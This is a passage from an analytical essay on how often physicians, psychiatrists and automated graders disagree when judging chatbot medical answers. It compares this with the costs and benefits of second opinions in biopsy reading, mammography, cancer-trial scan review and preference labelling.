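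The remaining 81.8% includes real differences between replies, pattern noise and occasion noise. Nobody graded the same case twice, so the two kinds of noise cannot be separated, but occasion noise could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked twice at breast biopsies with atypical cells and gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Matching cases to physicians' specialties made no detectable difference to how much the physicians disagreed. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded.

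### Vague questions and uncertain medicine

The disagreement might arise because many medical questions have no settled answer. HealthBench can be used to test this, because physicians had separately labelled, as a group, the kind of uncertainty in many of its conversations.

| Kind of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
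| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds that physicians disagreed by 2.55 (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). Real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference, with an odds ratio of 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25). Physicians can apparently agree that a reply handled an open medical question well if the question is clear and includes enough context.

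If physicians had split on the vague conversations as often as on the clear ones, the overall rate of splits in the table would have been 13% instead of 19%. Borgohain and Mariathas call the effect of the kind of uncertainty small because it explains only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians split. But that statistic measures how well the label predicts individual cases, and a cause can be worth fixing even if it predicts them poorly.

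The comparison may be flawed because a good reply to a vague question should usually ask for the missing details. Graders may find it harder to judge whether a reply asked enough than whether it stated a fact correctly. Test designers can't simply remove vague questions, because real users ask them, but they could write into the criterion what a reply should do when information is missing.

### Similar tests in Japan, China and Germany

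Three groups published similar studies of physicians in 2026. None repeated the analysis of variance, but all measured how often physicians agreed with each other and how well automated graders matched the physicians.

Two of the groups used macro-F1, as OpenAI had. F1 for the verdict "met" is high only if the grader finds most of the criteria that physicians considered met and rarely adds others. Macro-F1 averages this with the F1 for "not met". In HealthBench, 77% of the physicians' grades were "met", so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with 77% of them but have a macro-F1 of only 0.44. OpenAI reported 0.709 for its GPT-4.1 grader. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on 3,000 cases and found 0.707.

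In Japan, Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to local medicines, guidelines and emergency services. In China, *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) had two separate groups of physicians make the same 82,500 judgments of answers from 11 models. In Germany, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) had ten physicians grade short answers to exam-style questions without calibration or discussion. The HealthBench kappa in the table is an estimate from the published rates.

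| | Physicians with one another | Automated grader with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 78% agreement, kappa about 0.4 | Macro-F1 0.71 |
| Japan | 76% agreement, kappa 0.51, macro-F1 0.76 | Macro-F1 0.85 (best of nine) |
| China | Macro-F1 0.71 to 0.84, depending on the model | Macro-F1 0.76 (GPT-5.1), 0.83 (trained on physicians' labels) |
| Germany | 84% agreement, kappa 0.61 | 88% agreement, kappa 0.69 (best of nine) |

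In the Japanese study, all nine automated graders matched the physicians' final verdicts more closely than the physicians had matched one another. This doesn't show that the graders were better than a physician, because the researchers had settled the physicians' disagreements to reach those verdicts. If two equally accurate physicians erred independently and agreed 76% of the time, each would be right about 86% of the time (0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76). By that estimate, the best grader was about as good as one physician.

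The German study scored each physician against the majority of the other nine, which is the fairer comparison. The physicians' average kappa was 0.71, and the best automated grader, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.69 against the full panel.

The advantage of the Chinese grader trained on physicians' labels may not carry over to new cases. Zheng and colleagues tested it on answers from models it had not seen, but apparently on the same 250 medical cases, so it could have learned how physicians applied those particular criteria. The untrained GPT-5.1 was much stricter than the physicians, judging 37% of the criteria met, compared with 51% and 54% for the two groups of physicians.

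Automated graders had other weaknesses that an average does not show. In the German study, four of five models rated their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than models from other families did. Physicians could decline to judge answers outside their expertise, and the typical physician did so for 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of answers to the hardest. By contrast, seven of the nine automated graders declined at most 0.5% of the time overall. In the Japanese study, the main automated grader changed 7.3% of its verdicts when it judged the same replies again by the same criteria.

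The physicians in Japan also found mistakes in HealthBench. More than a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from the original criteria rather than the translation. One criterion took away 8 points for correct first aid. In another case, a reply could gain 7 points and lose 10 for the same advice to stop a medicine. Raters who apply such criteria consistently will agree with one another but produce wrong scores.

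A criterion that is right in one country can also be wrong in another. In a conversation about chest pain, the translated criteria required Brazilian emergency numbers, so none of 54 replies to a Japanese user earned the points for telling the user to call an ambulance. After the physicians adapted the criterion, 48 of the replies earned them.

The German physicians probably agreed more often because they had a reference answer in front of them and the answers were short. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern across several tasks done by medical experts in one project. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.93 when they matched a model's citations to source passages and 0.74 when they checked whether an answer contained a required statement. It was 0.51 when they judged whether a statement was factually correct, without a list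 to check it against. Alpha depends on how common each verdict is, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

The psychiatrists had much less to check against. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, addiction and ADHD. The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. A user with a drinking problem might state it outright or only hint that evenings had become "more... elaborate". Four AI models wrote 360 answers in total.

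In a 90-minute calibration session, the three psychiatrists reviewed the rubric, scored practice answers and discussed their differences. They then separately scored each answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it. The table shows the intraclass correlation (ICC) for each quality. The last column is calculated from the first.

| Quality | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Raters needed for 0.75 |
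|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 | 32 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 | 16 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 | 14 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 | 12 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.44 | 12 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.51 | 9 |
| Practical next steps | 0.27 | 0.53 | 8 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 | 8 |
| All ratings together | 0.27 | 0.53 | 9 |

By the scale the researchers used, anything below 0.40 is poor and 0.75 or above is excellent.

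The psychiatrists' scores may have been close together despite these low figures. The ICC is the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers, so it falls when the answers are similar in quality. Suppose the noise in the scores has a variance of 0.5. If the real differences between answers also have a variance of 0.5, the ICC is 0.50, but if they have a variance of only 0.185, it is 0.27. Many answers scored near the top of the scale (the psychiatrists' average scores were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64), so the answers may have differed little in quality. Kappa can also be low despite close agreement when the flagged event is rare.

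Jafari and colleagues also measured disagreement directly, as the average distance of the three scores from their mean. For example, scores of 4, 4 and 5 give 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. Disagreement was 0.60 for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD.

The researchers conclude that experts disagree most where safety matters most. But the experts disagreed slightly more about hallucinations (0.602) than about suicide (0.598), though hallucinations are also serious. The difference between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant (p = 0.022), but ADHD had the lowest disagreement of the ten categories and suicide nearly the highest. Picking out such extremes makes a chance difference look more convincing. The pattern is plausible, but it would need to be confirmed with a new set of answers.

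### What more raters would achieve

Averaging several ratings makes them more reliable because the noise partly cancels out while the real differences between answers remain. With k raters, the variance of the noise falls to 1/k of its original size, which gives:

ICC of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

For all ratings together, three raters give 3 × 0.27 / (1 + 2 × 0.27), or 0.53. Eight raters would give just under 0.75, and nine would give 0.77.

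The formula measures how repeatable the average is. If another nine psychiatrists from the same population scored the same answers, their averages would correlate with the original nine's at about 0.77. The formula does not measure whether either set of averages is correct, or whether any psychiatrist would agree with them.

This matters most when raters hold different standards. Suppose half of all psychiatrists would give an answer a 4 for boundaries because it recommends professional help, and the other half would give it a 2 because it doesn't say it comes from an AI. As a team hires more psychiatrists, the average approaches 3. On the rubric, a 3 means that the answer has a partial disclaimer and is slightly too directive, which none of them believes. With nine raters, the score would also depend on whom the team hired. Six lenient raters and three strict ones would average 3.3, and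 the reverse would average 2.7.

An average can still be useful for comparing two models. If the same raters score both models and each rater is strict or lenient by a constant amount, that amount cancels out. The average is much less useful for deciding whether an answer is safe enough to show to a suicidal person.

### Three outlooks

Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist afterwards and found three outlooks. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and usually accepted a harmless one even if it could have helped more. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure. Psychiatrist C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, and gave the lowest scores on average.

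The raters disagreed most sharply about boundaries. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers (92%) a score of 2, and explained in the interview that a high score required the chatbot to state that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

The researchers argue that this disagreement is principled and that better measurement would not remove it. As B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." Two points support the researchers' view: C described a clear rule that accounts for the scores, and a reasonable clinician could hold either position.

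But the study can't show that most of the disagreement was of this kind. Each outlook was held by only one of the three raters, so the study can't distinguish a school of thought from a personal habit. The researchers searched the interviews for explanations of patterns they had already found in the scores, and people can usually give a coherent reason for a score after the fact. Nobody scored an answer twice, so some of the disagreement may reflect raters' inconsistency with themselves. The raters had only one 90-minute calibration session, and there was no comparison group with more training or a clearer rubric. The study therefore shows that this session was not enough for these three people, but not that a longer one would have failed.

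The rubric may have caused some of the disagreement over boundaries. A 2 is for answers that both lack a disclaimer and give a diagnosis or treatment plan, while a 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation to seek care when needed. An answer that recommends a doctor, makes no diagnosis and never mentions that it comes from an AI fits neither description. A and C could each have scored such an answer by the part of the description they considered more important.

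Some of the statistics also support less than the researchers claim. When A gave a 4 for boundaries, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases, but C gave a 2 to nearly everything. The researchers interpret the alpha of −0.20 for boundaries as one psychiatrist scoring high when others scored low, but a fixed difference in strictness can produce the same result. If three raters each gave one score to every answer, and no two raters used the same score, alpha would be about −0.5.

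C gave the highest scores of the three for severity and likelihood of harm, averaging above 4.7 on both. On the rubric Jafari and colleagues used, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C saw the least harm unless C used the scale backwards. Jafari and colleagues instead take the scores to mean that C saw the most harm, which would fit the proposed demanding outlook more neatly.

### Evidence from other clinicians

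Agreement was also low in a panel larger than the three psychiatrists. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.31 among 27 clinicians who rated how concerning a chatbot's replies were in mental health conversations. Two clinicians' ratings correlated at 0.41, while a clinician's ratings correlated with an AI judge's at 0.49. The judge is still not an ideal stand-in, because a judge that perfectly captured what the clinicians' ratings have in common would correlate with a single clinician at about 0.64, the square root of 0.41.

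There is separate evidence that physicians differ in their values. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 25 physicians 50 dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. Agreement between the physicians, measured by kappa, was 0.24, and in 24 of the dilemmas no more than 70% of them chose the same option. The researchers also estimated how much weight each physician gave to the patient's wishes, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm and fairness. The weights were clearly unequal for 11 of the 25 physicians, compared with about one expected by chance.

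The study shows that two physicians can disagree without either being careless or misinformed. The researchers chose these dilemmas because both options were medically reasonable, so the study can't show how often values cause disagreement in ordinary grading.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers about serious mental health situations and agreed 71 to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. These figures look higher than an ICC of 0.27 but are not comparable with it, because they are raw agreement on a yes-or-no question. If half of the answers were undesirable, kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54. If only a fifth were, kappa would be 0.09 to 0.28, about the same as the psychiatrists' ICCs. OpenAI chose difficult conversations, so undesirable answers may have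 been common, which would make the higher range more likely.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that clinicians can agree about suicide risk. Six clinicians trained together on a detailed rubric, and three of them rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety. The researchers checked agreement after every 30 conversations and gave the clinicians feedback. Overall alpha was 0.77.

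Their form broke the five aspects into 30 specific items with instructions. The rubric also settled the question that divided A and C by classing failure to disclose that the chatbot is an AI as less than ideal but unlikely to cause harm. A clinician who personally considers disclosure essential can still apply that rule.

The two studies used different conversations, scales and statistics, so the rubric and training may not explain the whole difference. Bentley and colleagues' raters also worked for Spring Health, which developed the test, and may already have shared a way of working. They still disagreed in about 25% of comparisons. In the most common kind of disagreement, one clinician considered the chatbot's behaviour best practice and another thought it had a high potential for harm.

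An AI judge using the same form agreed with the clinicians' majority verdicts with an alpha of 0.81. But the four AI judges tested caught only 77 to 85% of the behaviour that clinicians rated potentially harmful by consensus, so a high alpha did not mean the judges could replace clinicians on the most serious cases.

### Setting a policy or keeping the split

When standards conflict, a developer can choose one. For example, the people responsible for a chatbot's behaviour have to decide whether it must tell a distressed user that it is an AI. Once they have decided, raters only have to check whether the answer contains that statement.

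Jafari and colleagues object to pushing experts towards agreement. They argue that longer calibration may teach experts to conform, and that discussion presupposes a right answer. This is a good objection if the developer wants to know what psychiatrists independently think, but a weaker one if the developer wants them to apply a policy, because conformity to the policy is then the aim. Even then, the developer should not present the resulting agreement as proof that the profession supports the policy.

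A policy can also help some people and harm others. Strict disclaimers may stop some users from relying too heavily on a chatbot, but as Jafari and colleagues point out, they may also drive away people who have no other source of help. Averaging the psychiatrists' scores still involves a choice between these outcomes, because the weight each outlook gets depends on how many psychiatrists who hold it the company hired.

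The alternative is to keep every rating. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their outlook before they begin, and storing that outlook with each score. A developer could then see when an answer satisfies clinicians who focus on immediate harm but not those who focus on getting people into care. A crisis line might give more weight to raters whose outlook suits its callers, but this would be harder for a general chatbot because it serves so many kinds of user.

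Keeping the ratings preserves useful information only if there are enough of them. If two of three psychiatrists approve of an answer, the true share of psychiatrists who would approve could be from about 9% to 99% (95% confidence interval). Estimating a share near one half to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 raters. Most teams could not afford that many for every answer, but they could for a short list of recurring questions, such as whether a chatbot should always disclose that it is an AI.

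Replacing the experts with a single model would hide their disagreements. Chandak and colleagues gave each dilemma to 12 models ten times. The typical model gave the same answer in at least nine of the ten runs on 82% of the dilemmas, and the models were no less consistent on the dilemmas that divided physicians most. A developer who used one such model as a grader would get consistent verdicts that reflect one set of priorities.

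A team can test whether its raters differ in their standards by writing out A's rule and C's rule for boundaries and having both psychiatrists score new answers under each rule, with some hidden repeats. If they agree under either rule, they originally disagreed about which rule to use, and the developer has to choose one. If they still disagree, the rule is unclear or the psychiatrists are applying it inconsistently, and the hidden repeats would help show which.

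## What second opinions cost and which cases need them

Few teams can afford to have nine clinicians review every chatbot answer, so they have to decide which answers need a second opinion and how much to spend on it. Researchers have studied this choice closely for breast biopsies, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample under a microscope.

### Second opinions on breast biopsies

In *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation* (2016), Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues used 6,900 readings from a study whose first results they had published in 2015. In that study, 115 American pathologists each classified 60 biopsies, one slide per biopsy, as harmless, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it), DCIS or invasive cancer. Their diagnoses matched an expert panel's 75.3% of the time overall, with 96% agreement for invasive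 cancer but only 48% for atypia.

The panel's atypia diagnoses were open to doubt. When its three members first read the cases they later agreed were atypia, each working alone, they diagnosed atypia in only 80% of their readings.

To estimate the effect of second opinions, Elmore and colleagues simulated them using every possible trio of pathologists who had read the same biopsy. If the first two agreed, the simulation used their diagnosis. If they disagreed, it used the third pathologist's diagnosis when that matched one of the first two, and the middle diagnosis when all three differed. The table shows five of the results.

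| Second opinion | Diagnoses that differed from the panel's |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
| Only if the first diagnosis is invasive cancer | 23.9% |
| If the first pathologist wants one or laboratory policy requires it | 19.2% |
| Every biopsy | 18.1% |
| Every biopsy, using only pathologists who read at least ten a week | 14.3% |

Getting a second opinion on every biopsy removed about a quarter of the errors. The two pathologists disagreed about 30% of the time and a third reading was then needed, so this strategy took an average of 2.3 readings per biopsy. The busiest pathologists did best, but only 40 of the 115 were in this group, too few to read everyone's biopsies.

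About two thirds of American pathology laboratories have a policy on second opinions, and most of those policies require one for new diagnoses of invasive cancer. In the simulation, that rule made no detectable difference, because pathologists rarely miss invasive cancer or mistake something else for it. Elmore and colleagues note that a check may still be worthwhile before a patient starts serious treatment.

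The pathologists' own doubts were a better guide to which readings needed a second opinion. The pathologists wanted one on 35% of their readings, including two thirds of those in which they diagnosed atypia. They were wrong in 37% of the readings on which they wanted a second opinion and 18% of the others, so that 35% contained about 53% of the errors. Getting second opinions when the pathologist wanted one or laboratory policy required one achieved about five sixths of the improvement that came from getting them for every biopsy.

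No strategy reduced the error rate for atypia below 34%. A majority vote barely improves accuracy when readers are right only about half the time, so the improvement on atypia probably came mostly from the rule of taking the middle diagnosis. If one pathologist calls a case of atypia harmless, another calls it DCIS and a third gets it right, the middle diagnosis is atypia, which is correct.

These results come from independent readings of a single slide. In practice, pathologists often have several slides, and only about half said they usually hide their diagnosis from the colleague they consult.

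*Second opinion strategies in breast pathology* (2018) estimates what such strategies would cost across the United States. The researchers estimated that a single pathologist's diagnosis would match the panel's 92.2% of the time in ordinary practice, which has fewer difficult biopsies than the test did. A second opinion on every biopsy would raise this to 95.1%. But the cheapest strategy was to seek one only when the first diagnosis was atypia, DCIS or invasive cancer, which reduced the projected cost of care in the following year from $6.049 billion to $5.907 billion. American women have about 1.6 million breast biopsies a year, so this would save roughly $90 per biopsy.

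The selective strategy saves money by preventing unnecessary treatment, which fell from 4.7% of biopsies to 1.8%. It cannot find disease in biopsies the first pathologist called harmless, because nobody looks at them again. Checking every biopsy left the fewest women undertreated (2.6%). The estimate covers only 12 months, which favours the selective strategy because some costs of a missed diagnosis come later.

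### The price of one more cancer

A second reader adds directly to the cost of breast screening. Posso, Carles and colleagues (2016), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, compared three strategies using records of 28,636 women screened in Barcelona. Two radiologists had read every mammogram, and the researchers estimated what would have happened if the first radiologist had decided alone, either for everyone or only for women who had been screened before.

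| | Single reading | Double reading at first screen only | Double reading for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 137 | 138 | 148 |
| Total cost | €1,135,445 | €1,188,756 | €1,318,968 |

Double reading for everyone found 11 more cancers than single reading and cost €183,523 more, or €16,684 per additional cancer. About 72% of the extra cost was for staff time, at roughly €4.60 per woman, and nearly all the rest was for follow-up tests.

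Posso and colleagues concluded that double reading did not appear cost-effective, partly because each additional cancer it detected cost €16,684, about twice the average of €8,287 under single reading. But additional cancers usually cost more than the average to detect, because the first reader has already found the easier ones. Whether €16,684 is too much depends on the benefit of finding a cancer earlier, which the study did not measure.

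The researchers also described the detection rates as similar, using a statistical test meant for separate groups of women. Both strategies were applied to the same women, so the test is a poor guide to whether the second reader helped. A better reason for caution is that six of the 11 additional cancers were DCIS, and some of these may have been overdiagnosed. Counting only the five invasive cancers raises the cost to about €36,700 each.

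In Barcelona, double reading found 11 additional cancers. Only one was at a first screen, at a cost of €53,312. The other ten were in women who had been screened before, at about €13,000 each. With so few cancers, this split could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support reserving double reading for first screens on the grounds that the radiologist has no earlier mammogram for comparison.

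Von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues (2018), in *Screening mammography*, tested breast density as another way to choose which mammograms need a second reader. Dense tissue can hide a cancer, so one reader might be enough for women whose breasts are mostly fat. The researchers followed 54,808 Danish women whose mammograms two radiologists had read independently. Double reading had a sensitivity of 72.0%, compared with 65.6% for the first reader alone and 61.6% for the second.

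The table, calculated from their counts, shows how many more cancers the two readers flagged together than either would have flagged alone.

| Breast density | Women | More than first reader alone | More than second reader alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mostly fat) | 15,587 | 6 (0.4 per 1,000) | 17 (1.1 per 1,000) |
| 2 | 21,673 | 17 (0.8 per 1,000) | 21 (1.0 per 1,000) |
| 3 | 14,787 | 13 (0.9 per 1,000) | 19 (1.3 per 1,000) |
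| 4 (very dense) | 2,761 | 1 (0.4 per 1,000) | 3 (1.1 per 1,000) |

Double reading helped about as much for the fattiest breasts as for the densest, though the numbers in the densest group are too small for a firm conclusion. Cancers are easier to see in fatty breasts, but they are common enough there that a single reader still misses some.

Choosing cases by density would also require measuring it reliably. Each radiologist put about 35% of women in the lowest category, but they agreed on only 28%. If a service let one radiologist decide which women needed a second reader, it would be relying on another judgment that varies between readers.

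### Third readers in drug trials

Drug trials need third opinions much more often than breast screening does. In many cancer trials, radiologists compare a patient's successive scans to decide when the disease has progressed. They usually follow the RECIST standard, which counts the disease as having progressed if the combined diameter of selected tumours grows by more than 20%, other tumours clearly grow, or a new tumour appears. Schmid, Raunig and colleagues (2021), in *Radiologists and Clinical Trials*, describe the usual form of central reading, in which two radiologists outside the hospital judge the scans independently and an adjudicator settles their disagreements.

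*What are RECIST 1.1 progressions made of?* (Beaumont, Cantini and colleagues, 2026) covers five lung cancer trials with 1,718 patients who had at least one follow-up scan. The two readers disagreed on whether or when the disease had progressed in 39.3% of patients. With a third reading for each disagreement, such a trial needs about 2.4 readings per patient, compared with 2.04 per woman in English breast screening.

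Much of this expense comes from small differences in timing. In about half of the disagreements, both readers saw progression but one reported it later, usually by one treatment cycle. The adjudicators, who had to choose one of the two readers' answers, accepted the disputed progression in 62.5% of cases.

How often a trial needs an adjudicator also depends on what its readers are asked to judge. Beaumont and Iannessi (2023), in *Can we predict discordant RECIST 1.1 evaluations in double read clinical trials?*, studied what appear to be the same five trials. For 21.0% of patients, readers disagreed about whether the disease had progressed at all, and for 41.0% they disagreed about the date. Asking only whether the disease had progressed would roughly halve the number of third readings, but the trial would lose information about how long the drug worked.

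A fixed threshold can also turn a tiny difference into a disagreement. Schmid and colleagues describe a patient whose tumours had grown by 19.7% according to one reader and 20.1% according to the other. Only the second figure counted as progression, so the case went to an adjudicator.

Some trial sponsors try to save money by making the readers less independent. One radiologist may choose the tumours that both will measure, or the two may discuss a patient before answering. Schmid and colleagues warn that letting one radiologist choose the tumours makes the result depend heavily on that choice, and that regulators do not accept answers given after discussion as independent readings. They consider disagreement of 25 to 40% normal and recommend investigating rates that are above the expected level or well below it.

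Central reading does not always change a trial's result. *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes in the AGITG INTEGRATE* describes a trial of a stomach and oesophageal cancer drug in which central reviewers disagreed with the hospitals about only 8 of 147 patients. Patients on the drug progressed at 0.39 times the rate of those on placebo according to the hospitals, and 0.40 times according to the reviewers. The hospital doctors did not know who was taking the drug, which removed one common source of bias, and the drug's effect was large enough that a few errors in progression dates would hardly change the result.

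### One label or several

A team collecting preference labels can spend its money on more items or on more labels per item. The calculation below does not test real raters. It assumes that every comparison has a right answer, that each label is wrong independently with probability 0.25, and that new items cost nothing.

With three labels per item, the majority is wrong if two or three of the raters are wrong:

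3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 0.156

Three labels reduce the error rate from 25% to 15.6%. A team can get the same result more cheaply by collecting two labels and paying for a third only if they differ. Two raters would disagree on 37.5% of items, so this takes an average of 2.375 labels per item.

To see whether the improvement is worth the money, suppose the team wants to know which of two models gives better answers, and model A's answer is really better 55% of the time. If labels are wrong with probability e, the share of labels that favour A is:

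observed share = 0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (true share − 0.5)

With an error rate of 25%, A appears to win only 52.5% of the time, so its lead looks half its true size. Chance variation shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so the team needs four times as many items to detect a lead half the size. When the two models are close, the number of items needed grows as 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate.

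The table shows what the team would need for an 80% chance of detecting A's lead at the 5% significance level. The last column gives the cost relative to perfect labels.

| Plan | Items | Labels | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One perfect label each | 785 | 785 | 1.0 |
| One label each | 3,140 | 3,140 | 4.0 |
| Two labels and a tie-breaker | 1,660 | 3,940 | 5.0 |
| Three labels each | 1,660 | 4,980 | 6.3 |

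One label per item is the cheapest of the realistic plans at any error rate e below 50%. Taking the majority of three labels reduces the number of items needed by a factor of ((3 − (1 − 2e)²)/2)², which is always less than 2.25, but it triples the number of labels per item. The tie-breaker plan comes close to the cost of single labels only when raters are barely better than guessing. Keeping all three votes instead of just the majority lowers the relative cost slightly, from 6.3 to 6.0.

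Training a reward model is more complicated than comparing two models, but it also involves finding general patterns across many items, so similar reasoning should roughly apply. This supports OpenAI's decision to collect only one label for most items in its summarisation project.

### When repeated labels are worth the money

The tie-breaker plan becomes cheaper than single labels once producing a new item costs more than about 0.54 times as much as a label. If an item costs as much as a label, the relative cost is 7.1 for the tie-breaker plan and 8.0 for single labels. Drug trials are an extreme example, because recruiting and treating another patient costs far more than another reading.

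A model can write two new answers to an existing question almost for free, so it often makes sense to collect preference labels on new pairs rather than label the same pair twice. Conversations that led to real harm, or questions in a language with few users, may be too scarce for this. Once a team has labelled every suitable item, it can improve the data only by getting better or additional labels for those items.

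Shared errors limit what either plan can achieve. Suppose every rater is fooled by the same 10% of items, perhaps because they contain a convincing false fact, and errs independently on one sixth of the others. Each rater is still wrong 25% of the time, but a majority of three is wrong 16.7% of the time, and no number of raters can bring the error rate below 10%. Collecting more items doesn't help either, because some of the new items will fool every rater too. The team would do better to pay for a different kind of check, such as a review by a fact-checker or an expert.

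If the pathologists had erred independently and there had been only two possible diagnoses, second opinions would have reduced the error rate in the biopsy readings from 24.7% to about 15.3%. In the simulation, the rate fell only to 18.1%, probably because some biopsies were difficult for nearly everyone.

Repeated labels are also worth paying for in evaluation sets, since a team may use the same items to compare dozens of models. Suppose one model gives the right verdict on 90% of items and another on 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated to the raters'. If 25% of the labels in the answer key are wrong, the models will score 70% and 65%, so half the gap disappears. If the key instead uses the majority of three such labels, they will score about 78% and 71%. The team pays for the extra labels once, whereas a larger set would make every later test more expensive. Google made a similar choice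 when it adjudicated only its small tuning set of eye photographs.

Repeated labels are also worthwhile when someone will act on an individual verdict, for example by releasing a model or banning a user, because labeling more items cannot correct a mistake in that verdict. Compared with one label, the tie-breaker plan uses an average of 1.375 more labels per case and prevents an error in 9.4% of cases. It is therefore worthwhile if preventing a wrong decision is worth more than about 15 labels.

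### The price of experts

The cheapest plan depends on how much a label costs relative to an item and how much an expert costs relative to an ordinary rater. The hourly rate alone does not determine it. If new items are free, doubling the price of every label doubles the cost of every plan, so the same plan remains cheapest.

By the formula above, one label from an expert who errs 10% of the time is worth about 2.6 labels from an ordinary rater who errs 25% of the time. If an expert label costs five times as much, ordinary labels are the better choice as long as all the errors are random. But if ordinary raters share a mistake that experts would catch, more ordinary labels cannot replace the expert.

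Expert judgments can be expensive. Each comparison in OpenAI's GDPval test took over an hour. The experts agreed 71% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 18% if every comparison has a right answer and experts err independently. The table uses the same target as before, a model that is really better 55% of the time, with one hour per comparison and an assumed rate of $100 an hour.

| Plan | Tasks | Expert hours | Cost of labels |
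|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison each | 1,870 | 1,870 | $187,000 |
| Two comparisons and a tie-breaker | 1,120 | 2,570 | $257,000 |
| Three comparisons each | 1,120 | 3,370 | $337,000 |

The single-label plan needs about 700 fewer hours of comparisons than the tie-breaker plan but about 750 more tasks. It therefore saves time overall only if an expert can write a new task and have it reviewed in less than about an hour. GDPval's tasks, which averaged five human reviews each, almost certainly took longer, so repeated comparisons would be the better choice here.

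The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* needed a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, or about $3 at the same assumed rate. At an error rate of 25%, single labels would be cheaper only if a new item cost less than about a minute of a lawyer's time. A new answer to an existing legal question costs less than that because a model writes it, but a new question costs more because an expert has to write its rubric.

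### Picking the hard cases in advance

A team could save money by getting second opinions only on items raters are likely to disagree about, but these items are hard to identify before anyone has labelled them.

Researchers have had some success predicting when experts will disagree about a photograph of the retina. Borgohain and Mariathas cite work by Raghu and colleagues that did so with an area under the ROC curve of 0.78.

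For HealthBench, Borgohain and Mariathas's model scored only 0.58 using features such as the length of the answer, the length of the criterion and how much the criterion depended on a value judgment. Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, did no better than guessing (0.485).

Suppose a team can get second opinions on a fifth of its items, and its raters would disagree on 22.5% of all items, as the physicians did. If the risk scores for divisive and other items follow bell curves of equal width, a predictor with an area under the ROC curve of 0.78 would catch about 47% of the divisive items. The HealthBench predictor, with an area of 0.58, would catch about 27%, only slightly more than the 20% that random picking would catch.

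Disagreement may be easier to predict for retinal photographs because graders look for a few specific marks, and a model can learn which marks are hard to see. Whether a chatbot asked enough questions depends more on the details of each conversation. But disagreement can be hard to predict in structured medical tasks too. Beaumont and Iannessi tried to predict it in the lung cancer trials from the readers' first assessment of each patient, but could predict few of the disagreements. Readers often chose to measure tumours in different organs, but even this only weakly predicted disagreement.

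Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians mostly agreed about clearly good or bad answers and disagreed about borderline ones. But the researchers judged the quality of an answer by the same physicians' verdicts. This limits the finding's usefulness, because a team would need those verdicts before it could tell which answers were borderline.

The first rater's own doubt is easier to collect. Its value for AI labels is inferred from the pathologists, who had doubts about roughly half of the cases they got wrong. A team could ask raters to mark items on which they want a second opinion, then check whether their error rate is higher on those items. Marking an item should not affect raters' pay, or they will learn to hide or exaggerate their doubts.

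Another option is to collect two labels for every item and add a third only when the first two disagree. But if each rater independently errs 25% of the time, 10% of the labels they agree on will be wrong, so the team still needs to check a random sample of the agreed items.
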